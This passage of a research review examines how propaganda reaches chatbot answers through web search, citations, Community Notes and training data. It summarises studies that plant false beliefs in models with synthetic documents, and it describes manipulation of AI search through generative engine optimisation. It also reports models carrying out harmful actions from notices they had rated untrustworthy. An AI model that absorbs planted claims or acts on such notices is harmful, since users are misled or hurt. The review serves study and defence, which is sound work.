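Telling a good newspaper from a bad one is harder than telling a government agency from an anonymous user, and it matters more for propaganda. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do it, using 132 real news sites whose reliability other researchers had scored. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that one of the sites gave a different figure and asked again.

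The models barely took reliability into account. In matched comparisons, they changed their answers more when the figure came from the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was at 51%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both effects were very weak. The result was similar when two of the models were given the claim as a snippet from a web search.

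Larger and newer models were better at rejecting wrong figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. A model's existing knowledge can therefore protect it from wrong figures, but only on familiar subjects.

The models could rate the sites' reliability better than their answers suggested. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with the professional scores. This step also made the models rely slightly more on reliable sites, but the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change in the models' answers rose only to about 0.09.

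Other studies found much stronger preferences between outlets, but they asked different questions. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model screenshots of news articles and changed only the name at the top. When asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", the model gave "yes" a probability of 99.8% relative to "no" under the name of *The New York Times*, and about 1% under that of the *National Enquirer*. They also report that the outlet's name outweighed the evidence in the article by about 1.8 to 1. The name's large effect is unsurprising because the question was about the source, and a model that rates the *Enquirer* as untrustworthy could still repeat its claims.

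For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names and asked which met higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially larger ones, strongly preferred certain outlets, and they tended to prefer the same ones. In another test, with real news articles, telling the models to disregard the source made little difference. Models also usually treated a web address or account name like the outlet it belonged to if the two looked similar. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted brand.

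These preferences could still affect which pages a chatbot shows or cites. The numerical questions better indicate whether it accepts a page's claims, and on those questions the models hardly distinguished between reputable and disreputable news sites.

### One bad page or two conflicting pages

In Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, what models believed depended heavily on whether a reputable page was available. They used GPT-4o to write about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of several sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Wikipedia to 4chan and fan fiction. Each document had a web address that matched its style, except for some rambling texts with no stated source. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if nothing better was available.

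In one task, only an unreliable document contained the answer. In another, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. The ranges in the table cover different sources and pairs of sources.

| Model | Errors with only an unreliable source | Errors when a reliable source contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91–96% | 18–46% |
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% |
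| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When a reliable document was available, their answers usually agreed with it. For o3, the error rate was 8% or less in eleven of the twelve pairings. Without a reliable document, most models copied the unreliable source almost every time, against explicit instructions. This fits the data void account and suggests that a warning about unreliable sources may not help much when a propaganda page is the only source available.

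The good results in the second task depend partly on how different the documents looked. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real Reuters reports and articles from unreliable sites on the same events, inserting a conflicting detail into each. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time and GPT-4o 29%, both above their averages on the invented documents. The researchers suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because their writing styles were more alike. Gemini sometimes declined to answer even though it correctly described the Reuters report as more trustworthy.

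The models did even worse on longer answers. When they wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, o3 used information from the unreliable one in 41% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. People often ask chatbots for summaries, so this task may reflect ordinary use better than questions with a single answer do.

### Results for newer models

Newer models still don't consistently act on their own judgements of a source. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords and changes of schedule, asked them to rate each notice's credibility, and then asked them to act on it. When the models had rated a notice as untrustworthy, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the five. This must be partly because the user had asked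 for the action, and models learn to follow instructions. Without the rating step, Gemini's overall rate of harmful actions rose from 29% to 48%, which matters because few users would think to ask for a rating first.

Telling a model that a source is useless doesn't fully solve the problem either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a test in which two reasoning models received a multiple-choice question along with another predictor's answer. Both models moved substantially towards that answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time.

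By contrast, the source can have a very large effect when models have to choose between pages. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They worked out which sites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of the two. The models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

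The site's name was part of the cause, because models chose the same item more often when the researchers relabelled it as coming from a favoured site. The effect weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the search results, which suggests that models use a site's name to fill gaps in what they know about an item. Song and colleagues did not test news. If models choose between news pages in the same way, the name would matter most for obscure events, where they have little other information. They could then choose a false passage on a favoured site over an accurate report on one they tend to avoid.

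## Which sites chatbots find and cite

A model can choose only among the pages its search returns. A trusted intermediary could therefore help propaganda before the model compares sources, either by moving the propaganda page up the search results or by appearing there itself with the same claim.

### How a search chooses pages

When someone asks about the ambulances, the chatbot turns the question into one or more search queries, such as the town's name with "mayor" and "ambulances sold". It sends them to an index, a search company's stored record of the web. If a page isn't in the index, the chatbot can't find it this way. FDD, a Washington think tank, reports that Claude searches through Brave and Gemini through Google's own index. OpenAI has used both Bing and Google for ChatGPT but discloses less about its arrangements.

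The search engine then ranks the pages that match. It considers relevance, meaning how closely a page's words and subject fit the query, and signs of authority, such as links from other sites. PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, shows how links can measure authority. Each page shares part of its own score equally among the pages it links to:

page's score = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum, over all pages linking to it, of (linking page's score ÷ number of links on that page)

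Suppose a newspaper article with a score of 100 contains 50 links, one of them to the ambulance story on the propaganda site. That link adds 0.85 × 100 ÷ 50, or 1.7, to the story's score, raising it from 0.15 to 1.85 if no other page links to it. A link from a blog post with a score of 1 and the same number of links would add only 0.017, a hundredth as much. The newspaper's link adds the same amount even if the article calls the story false. Today's search engines combine links with many other signals and keep the weights secret, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

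Links from Wikipedia probably improve a propaganda page's search rank less than Wikipedia's reputation suggests. Wikipedia uses a "nofollow" tag to ask search engines not to count its outgoing links, although Google treats the tag only as a hint. The links to the Pravda network that ISD found in newspapers and blogs are more likely to help, unless they have the same tag.

A higher rank probably matters most when a few local reports and a few propaganda pages match the same query. In a data void, a propaganda page may rank first without any inbound links, and on a heavily reported subject, one good link would still leave it below many news reports.

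Propagandists can also try to make their own pages more likely to appear in chatbots' answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 companies that sell this service. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, said in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that companies are building skills that a hostile state could easily use. Hannah Perry, another co-author of the study, said that the industry publishes new pages for brands and edits existing material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The same techniques can therefore be used for both direct crawling and trusted intermediaries.

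Finally, the model reads some of the results and selects what to use and what to cite. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 14,000 real conversations and found that models frequently use web pages without citing them. The pages a model does cite can also differ from its answer. In one of FDD's tests, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and cited pages that put the figure at 70% and 81%.

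### Audits of what chatbots cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. English Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations. PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research, had 3.3%.

That ranking may not hold for news about wars. The questions were all in English, and 280 were about the environment. The rest were about health and politics, with 175 on one and 257 on the other (the paper is inconsistent about which). Allaham and Diakopoulos removed questions focused on other countries, which would have excluded most questions about Ukraine. Only two news organisations, *The Guardian* and the US broadcaster PBS, were among the 25 most cited sites.

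About 59% of the 7,675 domains in the audit were cited only once. Copilot's 25 most-cited sites supplied 16% of its citations, compared with 28% to 32% for the other three chatbots. In the April 2025 audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot also cited the Pravda network on more questions than any other chatbot. The two findings may be connected, because a chatbot that draws on more obscure sites has more chances to pick up a propaganda page, but the audits used different questions and took place about a year apart.

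*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in real conversations from March to May 2025, and found that only 9% led to news outlets. News citations were concentrated in a few outlets, especially for OpenAI's models, which gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Among citations of outlets with a quality rating, 96% of OpenAI's, 92% of Google's and 90% of Perplexity's went to high-quality outlets.

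This is good evidence that chatbots usually cite reputable news sources, but the method would miss some propaganda. About a fifth of the news citations went to outlets without a quality rating. Yang also identified news outlets by matching domains to existing lists, so a new propaganda site posing as a local newspaper might not have counted as news. And most of the users weren't asking about politics.

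In Yang's data, models from the same company cited similar news outlets, while models from different companies often cited quite different ones. One would expect this if each company relies on its own index and ranking. Whether one company's chatbot cites a propaganda page is therefore a poor guide to whether another company's will.

In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, Yang also found that the quality of the outlets made no significant difference to which answer users preferred. A developer who relies on users' ratings to improve a chatbot would therefore have little incentive to make it cite better sources.

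FDD's audit deals most directly with propaganda, and its headline figure is much more alarming. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers. But FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned because of its Qatari government funding and its ties to Qatar's ruling family, and reports that the chatbots cited it 52% of the time. The quality ratings that Yang used rate Al Jazeera as high-quality. Excluding it on that basis would make the figure much lower than 57%.

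Wikipedia was again the most cited source, appearing for 80% of FDD's questions. The 3.6% in the other audit is Wikipedia's share of all citations, so the two figures are compatible. If every answer cited ten pages, one of them from Wikipedia, Wikipedia would have 10% of the citations but appear in 100% of the answers. FDD's figure better indicates how often a false sentence in a Wikipedia article might reach a user who asks about a war, though FDD told the chatbots to cite sources, which probably raised the number of citations.

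The Pravda network and the Russian news agency TASS appeared for 20% of FDD's neutral questions about Ukraine, or roughly four of only about 20. In response to a neutral question about the latest casualty figures, Claude cited a Pravda site, although the researchers found none in Google's first 100 results for the same words. A chatbot can evidently cite a page that few Google users would see.

### ISD's test of Russian sources

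*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a more focused test by ISD. The researchers wrote 15 questions on five subjects: NATO, peace talks, Ukrainian military recruitment, Ukrainian refugees and war crimes. They put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and collected 300 answers. They used new accounts and connected through Spain, France, Germany or Italy to match the language.

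They then checked whether each answer cited a source they could attribute to the Russian state. They counted official websites, state-controlled outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and sites with concealed ties to the state or its intelligence agencies. Nearly 18% of the answers cited at least one such source. Each subject had one question of each type below.

| Type of question | Example, on peace talks | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
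|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What the main obstacles to peace are | 11% |
| Biased | Why Ukraine refuses to end the war | 18% |
| Malicious | How Ukraine and NATO are prolonging the war for profit | 24% |

ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. Gemini was the only chatbot that sometimes declined to help with a biased or malicious question. Grok cited about the same number of Russian sources whatever the type of question. It also linked to posts on X by pro-Russian influencers, which ISD left out of its count. The language of the question made little difference. The chatbots cited a Russian source in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for French and German.

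Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues had found the network far more often, but both had asked about particular stories that it had published. ISD's questions were broader, so a search had many more pages to choose from. The difference fits the data void account. It also suggests that, on the main subjects of the war, a chatbot that cites Russian material is more likely to cite the outlets that the Pravda network copies than the network itself.

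The test measured where links led, but not whether the answers were false. A chatbot can cite the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position or to contradict it. Some questions also had accurate answers that suited Russia. One malicious question asked for examples of Ukraine forcing men off the street into the army, which established news outlets have reported. Nearly a quarter of the answers about recruitment cited a Russian source, and with only 15 questions, a few subjects like this could account for much of the overall figure.

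### What direct citation says about the two routes

Most of the Russian sources in the answers in ISD's test were sites that the state runs or can be shown to influence, so nobody had to plant the material in Wikipedia first. The Demos study found the same with a less familiar source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five companies' models about them in English, German and French. According to Nilsson-Julien, models from all five companies cited the foundation favourably in at least some answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of its articles as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

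These results are evidence against the claim that propaganda needs a trusted intermediary to get into a chatbot's answers. They don't show that the direct route does more harm, because this kind of audit can hardly detect propaganda that arrives through an intermediary. If ChatGPT had repeated a Kremlin claim from a Wikipedia article, ISD would have recorded a citation of Wikipedia and no Russian source.

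A direct citation also gives users some warning, since they can discount an answer that cites RT but have no reason to discount one that cites Wikipedia. This protection is limited because many readers don't know who runs the sites cited. DeepSeek, for example, cited the Strategic Culture Foundation, which has ties to Russian foreign intelligence. Some users do follow the links. According to an analysis reported by Espreso, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last quarter of 2025, though this was a small fraction of the traffic to the larger sites.

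One case in ISD's test did involve an intermediary, though not a trusted one. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article reposted on azerbaycan.com, a website with little reach in the countries where people speak those languages. The article appeared beside verified sources, which made it look more authoritative, and its web address didn't show that it came from RT.

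### The missing measurement

None of these audits traces a false answer to a Wikipedia article or other reputable page that repeats or cites propaganda, so we don't know how the two routes compare in live search.

A researcher could make the measurement with an open model and a search tool that records every page the model reads, including those it doesn't cite, because of the gap that Strauss and colleagues describe. For each false answer, the researcher would find the pages that contained the claim and check where each page got it. The researcher would then delete the claim from one page at a time and ask the question again. The intermediary was responsible if the false answer disappeared only when the claim was deleted from Wikipedia, and the direct route was responsible if it disappeared only when the claim was deleted from the RT article.

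The Wikipedia articles that link to the Pravda network would be a sensible place to start, particularly those on subjects with little other coverage. Outside researchers could start there with open models, but only the AI companies have full records of what their own chatbots read.

### Blocking domains

ISD recommends that companies block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. FDD suggests ranking state-aligned outlets lower when independent sources exist. Ranking them lower would help with well-covered subjects, but not when a propaganda page is the only result.

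Blocking deals with that case if the page is on a listed domain, but it can also hinder a journalist who has good reason to ask what RT reported. Labels avoid this problem, although a model may still base its answer on a page it has labelled as unreliable.

The list would need constant updating as operators move to new addresses, and chatbots aren't reliable enough to compile it. When FDD's researchers asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a set of sources, it missed Iran's Press TV and named a Cuban agency that wasn't in the set.

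Even a complete blocklist would not have caught the copy of an RT article on azerbaycan.com. A developer could catch such copies by comparing each page's wording with known state-media articles, much as Waight and colleagues did with training data. Neither check would catch a Wikipedia editor's paraphrase of a state-media article. GDI's small test of an exclusion list suggests that the material a blocklist misses could matter a great deal.

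A search tool could check Wikipedia's footnotes for listed domains, as a developer could before training, and warn the model when a sentence relies on one. A warning seems better than removal because a sentence with a bad source can still be accurate.

### EU rules and company practice

The EU banned its first Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik, in March 2022. Its list now includes 32 outlets, according to RUSI's *Defending Democracy*, among them RIA Novosti and the newspaper *Izvestia*, but some Russian state media are still not on it. A company that blocked only the sanctioned outlets would leave other Russian state sources available.

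In May 2024, the European Commission clarified that the sanctions also forbid making the listed outlets' content available to EU audiences through search engines and content-sharing platforms, as Science Feedback's *Sanctioned Russian media entities and individuals' content accessible on Telegram* explains. A chatbot that searches the web is similar to these services, but may summarise an article without displaying it. In October 2025, ISD asked the Commission to clarify how the rules apply when a chatbot cites a sanctioned outlet.

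The EU's Digital Services Act could add further duties. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks once the Commission has designated them. ISD thought ChatGPT was close to this threshold. OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT's search feature was far above it, at about 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025, according to LeadingAge Ohio's summary of a WIRED article.

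Companies' chatbots still handled sanctioned outlets very differently in 2026. In June and August, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word extracts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots supplied the content even after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

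RSF takes Meta AI's refusals as proof that compliance is technically possible, and it is, at least for requests that name the outlet. An ordinary question about the war doesn't mention RT, so the search system has to recognise the outlet among its results. RSF's test didn't measure how well Meta AI does that.

OpenAI told RSF that it would look more closely at the findings. It responded to the Demos study by saying that the researchers had used a retired model, available only to software developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw models in that study from its finished product, which has more safeguards. The distinction is fair, but it also means a blocklist built into ChatGPT or Vibe may not protect people who use another company's app based on the same model.

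Enforcement against ordinary websites is also patchy. ISD tested the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries and found that they blocked less than a quarter of attempts to reach sanctioned outlets. An AI company can enforce a ban more easily than an internet provider because it controls which pages its search tool fetches. But it would have difficulty blocking pages on other sites that repeat the outlets' claims, because the EU's list doesn't identify those pages.

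## Whether fact-checks and notes spread the claims they rebut

A fact-check of the ambulance story could do a lot of good if a chatbot searching for the story would otherwise find only propaganda. But the fact-check has to repeat the claim, and it probably links to the propaganda page. The link could raise that page's search rank, and a model trained on the fact-check might learn the claim without the denial. Some corrections even cite propaganda as evidence.

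### Links in rebuttals

ISD points out that a link can help the Pravda network even when the linking page refutes the network's claims. A link from a fact-checker or a large newspaper probably helps more than one from a blog.

However, few of the links come from rebuttals. Only about nine of the 303 pages that ISD read exposed the network. If all the links were worth the same, removing those nine pages would reduce the network's benefit by about 3%. Nobody appears to have measured how far such links move the network's pages up the search results.

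Fact-checkers can also avoid most of the harm by linking to an archived copy of the propaganda page. Such a link doesn't raise the site's search ranking or the score Common Crawl uses to decide how many of a site's pages to save. A "nofollow" tag offers weaker protection.

### Community Notes that cite the network

Rebuttals were much more common among the 153 Community Notes that linked to the network. About 25 of the notes dealt with a false February 2025 claim that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors, and mainly targeted fake E! News videos and related Pravda articles. Note writers pointed out that E! News had never published the videos and that their makers had misspelled Jean-Claude Van Damme's name.

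DFRLab concludes that the notes mostly cited the network to debunk it, but that some used its articles to justify pro-Kremlin claims. It doesn't report how many did so, and the number can't be worked out from its other figures. About 110 notes (72%) gave evidence against a claim, but these could include notes that used a Pravda article to dispute an accurate post. About 45 notes (29%) referred explicitly to Russian propaganda, which is a clearer sign of a rebuttal. The true share of rebuttals is probably well above 29%, and anyone could check by reading the 153 public notes.

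Many of these notes may never have appeared under a post. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports a 10.4% success rate for human-written notes that had received enough ratings. At that rate, X would have shown about 16 of the 153 notes.

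Notes are also a limited remedy. CheckFirst collected 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com in just over two months of early 2025, and described the sample as limited.

### Whether models train on the notes

X lets anyone download the text of Community Notes, so a developer could easily add them to a training collection. But X's rules forbid using its content to train a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots. Common Crawl's crawler probably captures few notes from X itself, because X's pages rely heavily on scripts that the crawler doesn't run. Notes may more often reach training data through news articles that quote them.

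X uses Community Notes to train versions of its own model, Grok. Miller and colleagues describe one version trained on Community Notes data to research and write notes, and another trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. They don't say whether the Grok that answers users' questions is also trained on notes.

### How AI-written notes choose sources

X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025. The largest, the team's own Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed widely. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a widely shown one. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted notes that contributors improve through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

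The Community Writer uses two models, which search the web and X, open pages and images, and don't write a note if they can't find adequate sources. One also receives the sources that users suggested most often when they asked for a note. These suggestions are links to other posts on X, so a group of users could presumably try to steer the model towards a post that repeats propaganda.

Other models then check the draft. If the post has a picture or video, one compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. When a note says a photograph shows an earlier event, for example, a cited page must contain the same photograph. Another model compares the draft with 100 recent notes that raters found helpful and 100 that failed.

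These checks test whether a source supports the note and whether raters are likely to approve it, but a Pravda article would support a note that repeated its claim. Miller and colleagues mention no list of unreliable sites. The main protection is human raters, who still decide which notes X shows and can mark a note down for poor sources. DFRLab's count ended before the AI writers started, and no newer count seems to exist, so it is unclear whether AI writers cite the network more or less often than people do.

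### Training on text marked as false

A chatbot that finds a fact-check through search can usually identify it as a rebuttal. Training on fact-checks is more concerning, because a model learns to predict every sentence in an article, including the one that states the false claim.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning prevents this. They repeated their training on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, but began each one with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed which parts were untrue.

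The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether it could trust the documents, it noticed the warning and recognised that the documents were false, but it had still learned their claims.

One change that did work was to use conversations instead of documents and begin each with an instruction telling the model that the facts were false but that it should pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false version. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs.

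The documents in this experiment were more like propaganda articles reprinted under a warning label than fact-checks. Each had a short warning followed by about 500 tokens of text supporting the claim. A typical fact-check states the claim once or twice and devotes the rest to evidence against it, so a model can learn much more from the denial. The experiment also used far more documents about one claim than fact-checkers would write.

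If a model picks up a false claim from a fact-check, the publisher's reputation may not strengthen the effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to feature well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model adopted the claims to about the same degree each time. This is also evidence against the idea that models learn claims more readily from reputable sources during training, although the documents never contradicted one another.

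### Whether the result holds in ordinary pretraining

Slocum and colleagues' model may have been unusually easy to mislead because it was already a finished chatbot when they trained it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that this kind of training can make a model treat invented things as real even when the documents never mention them. The model Qwen3-14B initially gave a 3% probability that Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real. After training on documents about an unrelated subject, it gave 53%.

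Nutter and colleagues also trained the version of the model from before post-training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. With this method, the figure for Tyrell Corporation was 18%. In a separate test with five false claims, the method planted them almost as strongly as the usual one, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 93. Damage to the finished chatbot therefore doesn't explain why models learn false claims from documents. It might affect how they treat warnings, but Nutter and colleagues didn't test that. Slocum and colleagues had also put a tag before each document, which Nutter and colleagues found reduces the damage.

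The pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues don't settle the question either, because the text they planted only promoted one company over another and contained no denials. No published study appears to have pretrained a model on ordinary fact-checks and then tested whether it gave the false claim or the correction as true.

Retracted scientific papers provide a rough natural test, since the web contains both the papers and the notices withdrawing them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models labeled 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted, and when they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They wrongly labeled only 28 of 34,070 other papers as retracted.

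This suggests that a model often fails to connect a claim with a denial published elsewhere. But very few papers are retracted, so "no" is a sensible answer about a paper the model doesn't know well. Thelwall also asked about the papers' status, not whether their findings were true. A fact-check should be easier to learn from than a retraction notice, because it puts the claim and the evidence against it on the same page.

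### How the wording of a correction matters

The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu is more encouraging. Models trained on corrected versions of the Facebook posts said in only three answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one answer from models trained on neutral text. That difference is too small to show that the corrections spread the claim.

In their follow-up test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. The accurate wording was that police had charged people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose, and the misleading wording was "arrests for arson".

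| Training passages | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people, accurate wording | 0% |
| 183 people, accurate wording | 0% |
| 24 people, misleading wording | 58.3% |
| 183 people, misleading wording | 66.7% |

A fact-check that corrected the number but kept the phrase "arrests for arson" could therefore teach a model the more important part of the falsehood. A plain account of what the police did would be safer. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 answers for each type of passage, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three training runs.

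Corrections can also arrive after a model has learned a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on the true ones. Where the original training had replaced true statements with false ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But they picked the right city in the guessing game only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. Models that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals picked it 88.4% of the time. Where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected models picked the right city 82.7% of the time. This second case is closer to the web, where propaganda usually adds to accurate text without removing it.

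### Fact-checks as lessons

Developers can also turn fact-checks into training examples that show a model how to respond to a false claim. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small chatbot models on a mixture of 30,609 ordinary questions and answers and 1,611 false claims paired with corrections based on fact-checkers' work. On average, the models rejected 46% of 200 new false claims before fine-tuning and 76% after it.

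The effect partly carried over to other subjects. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of scientific ones and 62% of political ones.

All 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. But the models also improved on a separate test of common misconceptions, from 40% to 53%, which suggests they had learned more than blanket rejection. Raza and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the ordinary questions alone, but when they raised the share of corrections in one model's training from 2% to 20%, its rejection rate rose from 65% to 85%, so the corrections probably contributed.

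These results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues because the two studies trained models differently. Raza and colleagues taught the models to answer a false claim with its correction, while Slocum and colleagues trained a model to reproduce documents that supported the claim. A developer who wants a model to benefit from fact-checks would probably do better to train it on them as questions and answers than to rely on the articles in a web crawl.

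### Weighing the two effects

For live search, the evidence favours fact-checks. In the preprint on fabrications from influence operations, models did better on the ones that fact-checkers had debunked, and the chatbots in Radina's small test cited fact-checkers when they rejected false claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman's results also suggest that one reliable document can prevent many errors. The benefit of giving the chatbot a reliable page to read seems to outweigh the harm of a slightly higher search rank for the propaganda page.

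For training, the balance depends on how much of a fact-check's effect comes from the denial:

net effect = push against the claim − push towards the claim

In the ambulance example, the forty surviving propaganda articles have a weight of 40. Suppose ten fact-checks also survive, each pushing 0.8 against the claim and 0.2 towards it. Together they offset 6 of the 40. If the model mostly missed the denials, so that the two numbers were reversed, the fact-checks would add 6 instead. Nobody has measured either number for real fact-checks. The warning-label experiment is most concerning for claims like the ambulance sale, which are plausible and which little other text contradicts.

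A researcher could measure the net effect by inventing several such events and pretraining small models on the same ordinary text. One model would also get articles asserting the false version, another fact-checks of it, a third plain accounts of what really happened, and a fourth nothing extra. If the model trained on fact-checks repeated the false version more often than the fourth model, the fact-checks would have spread the claim. Comparing the fact-check model with the one trained on plain accounts would show whether fact-checkers should repeat the claim less and say more about what happened.
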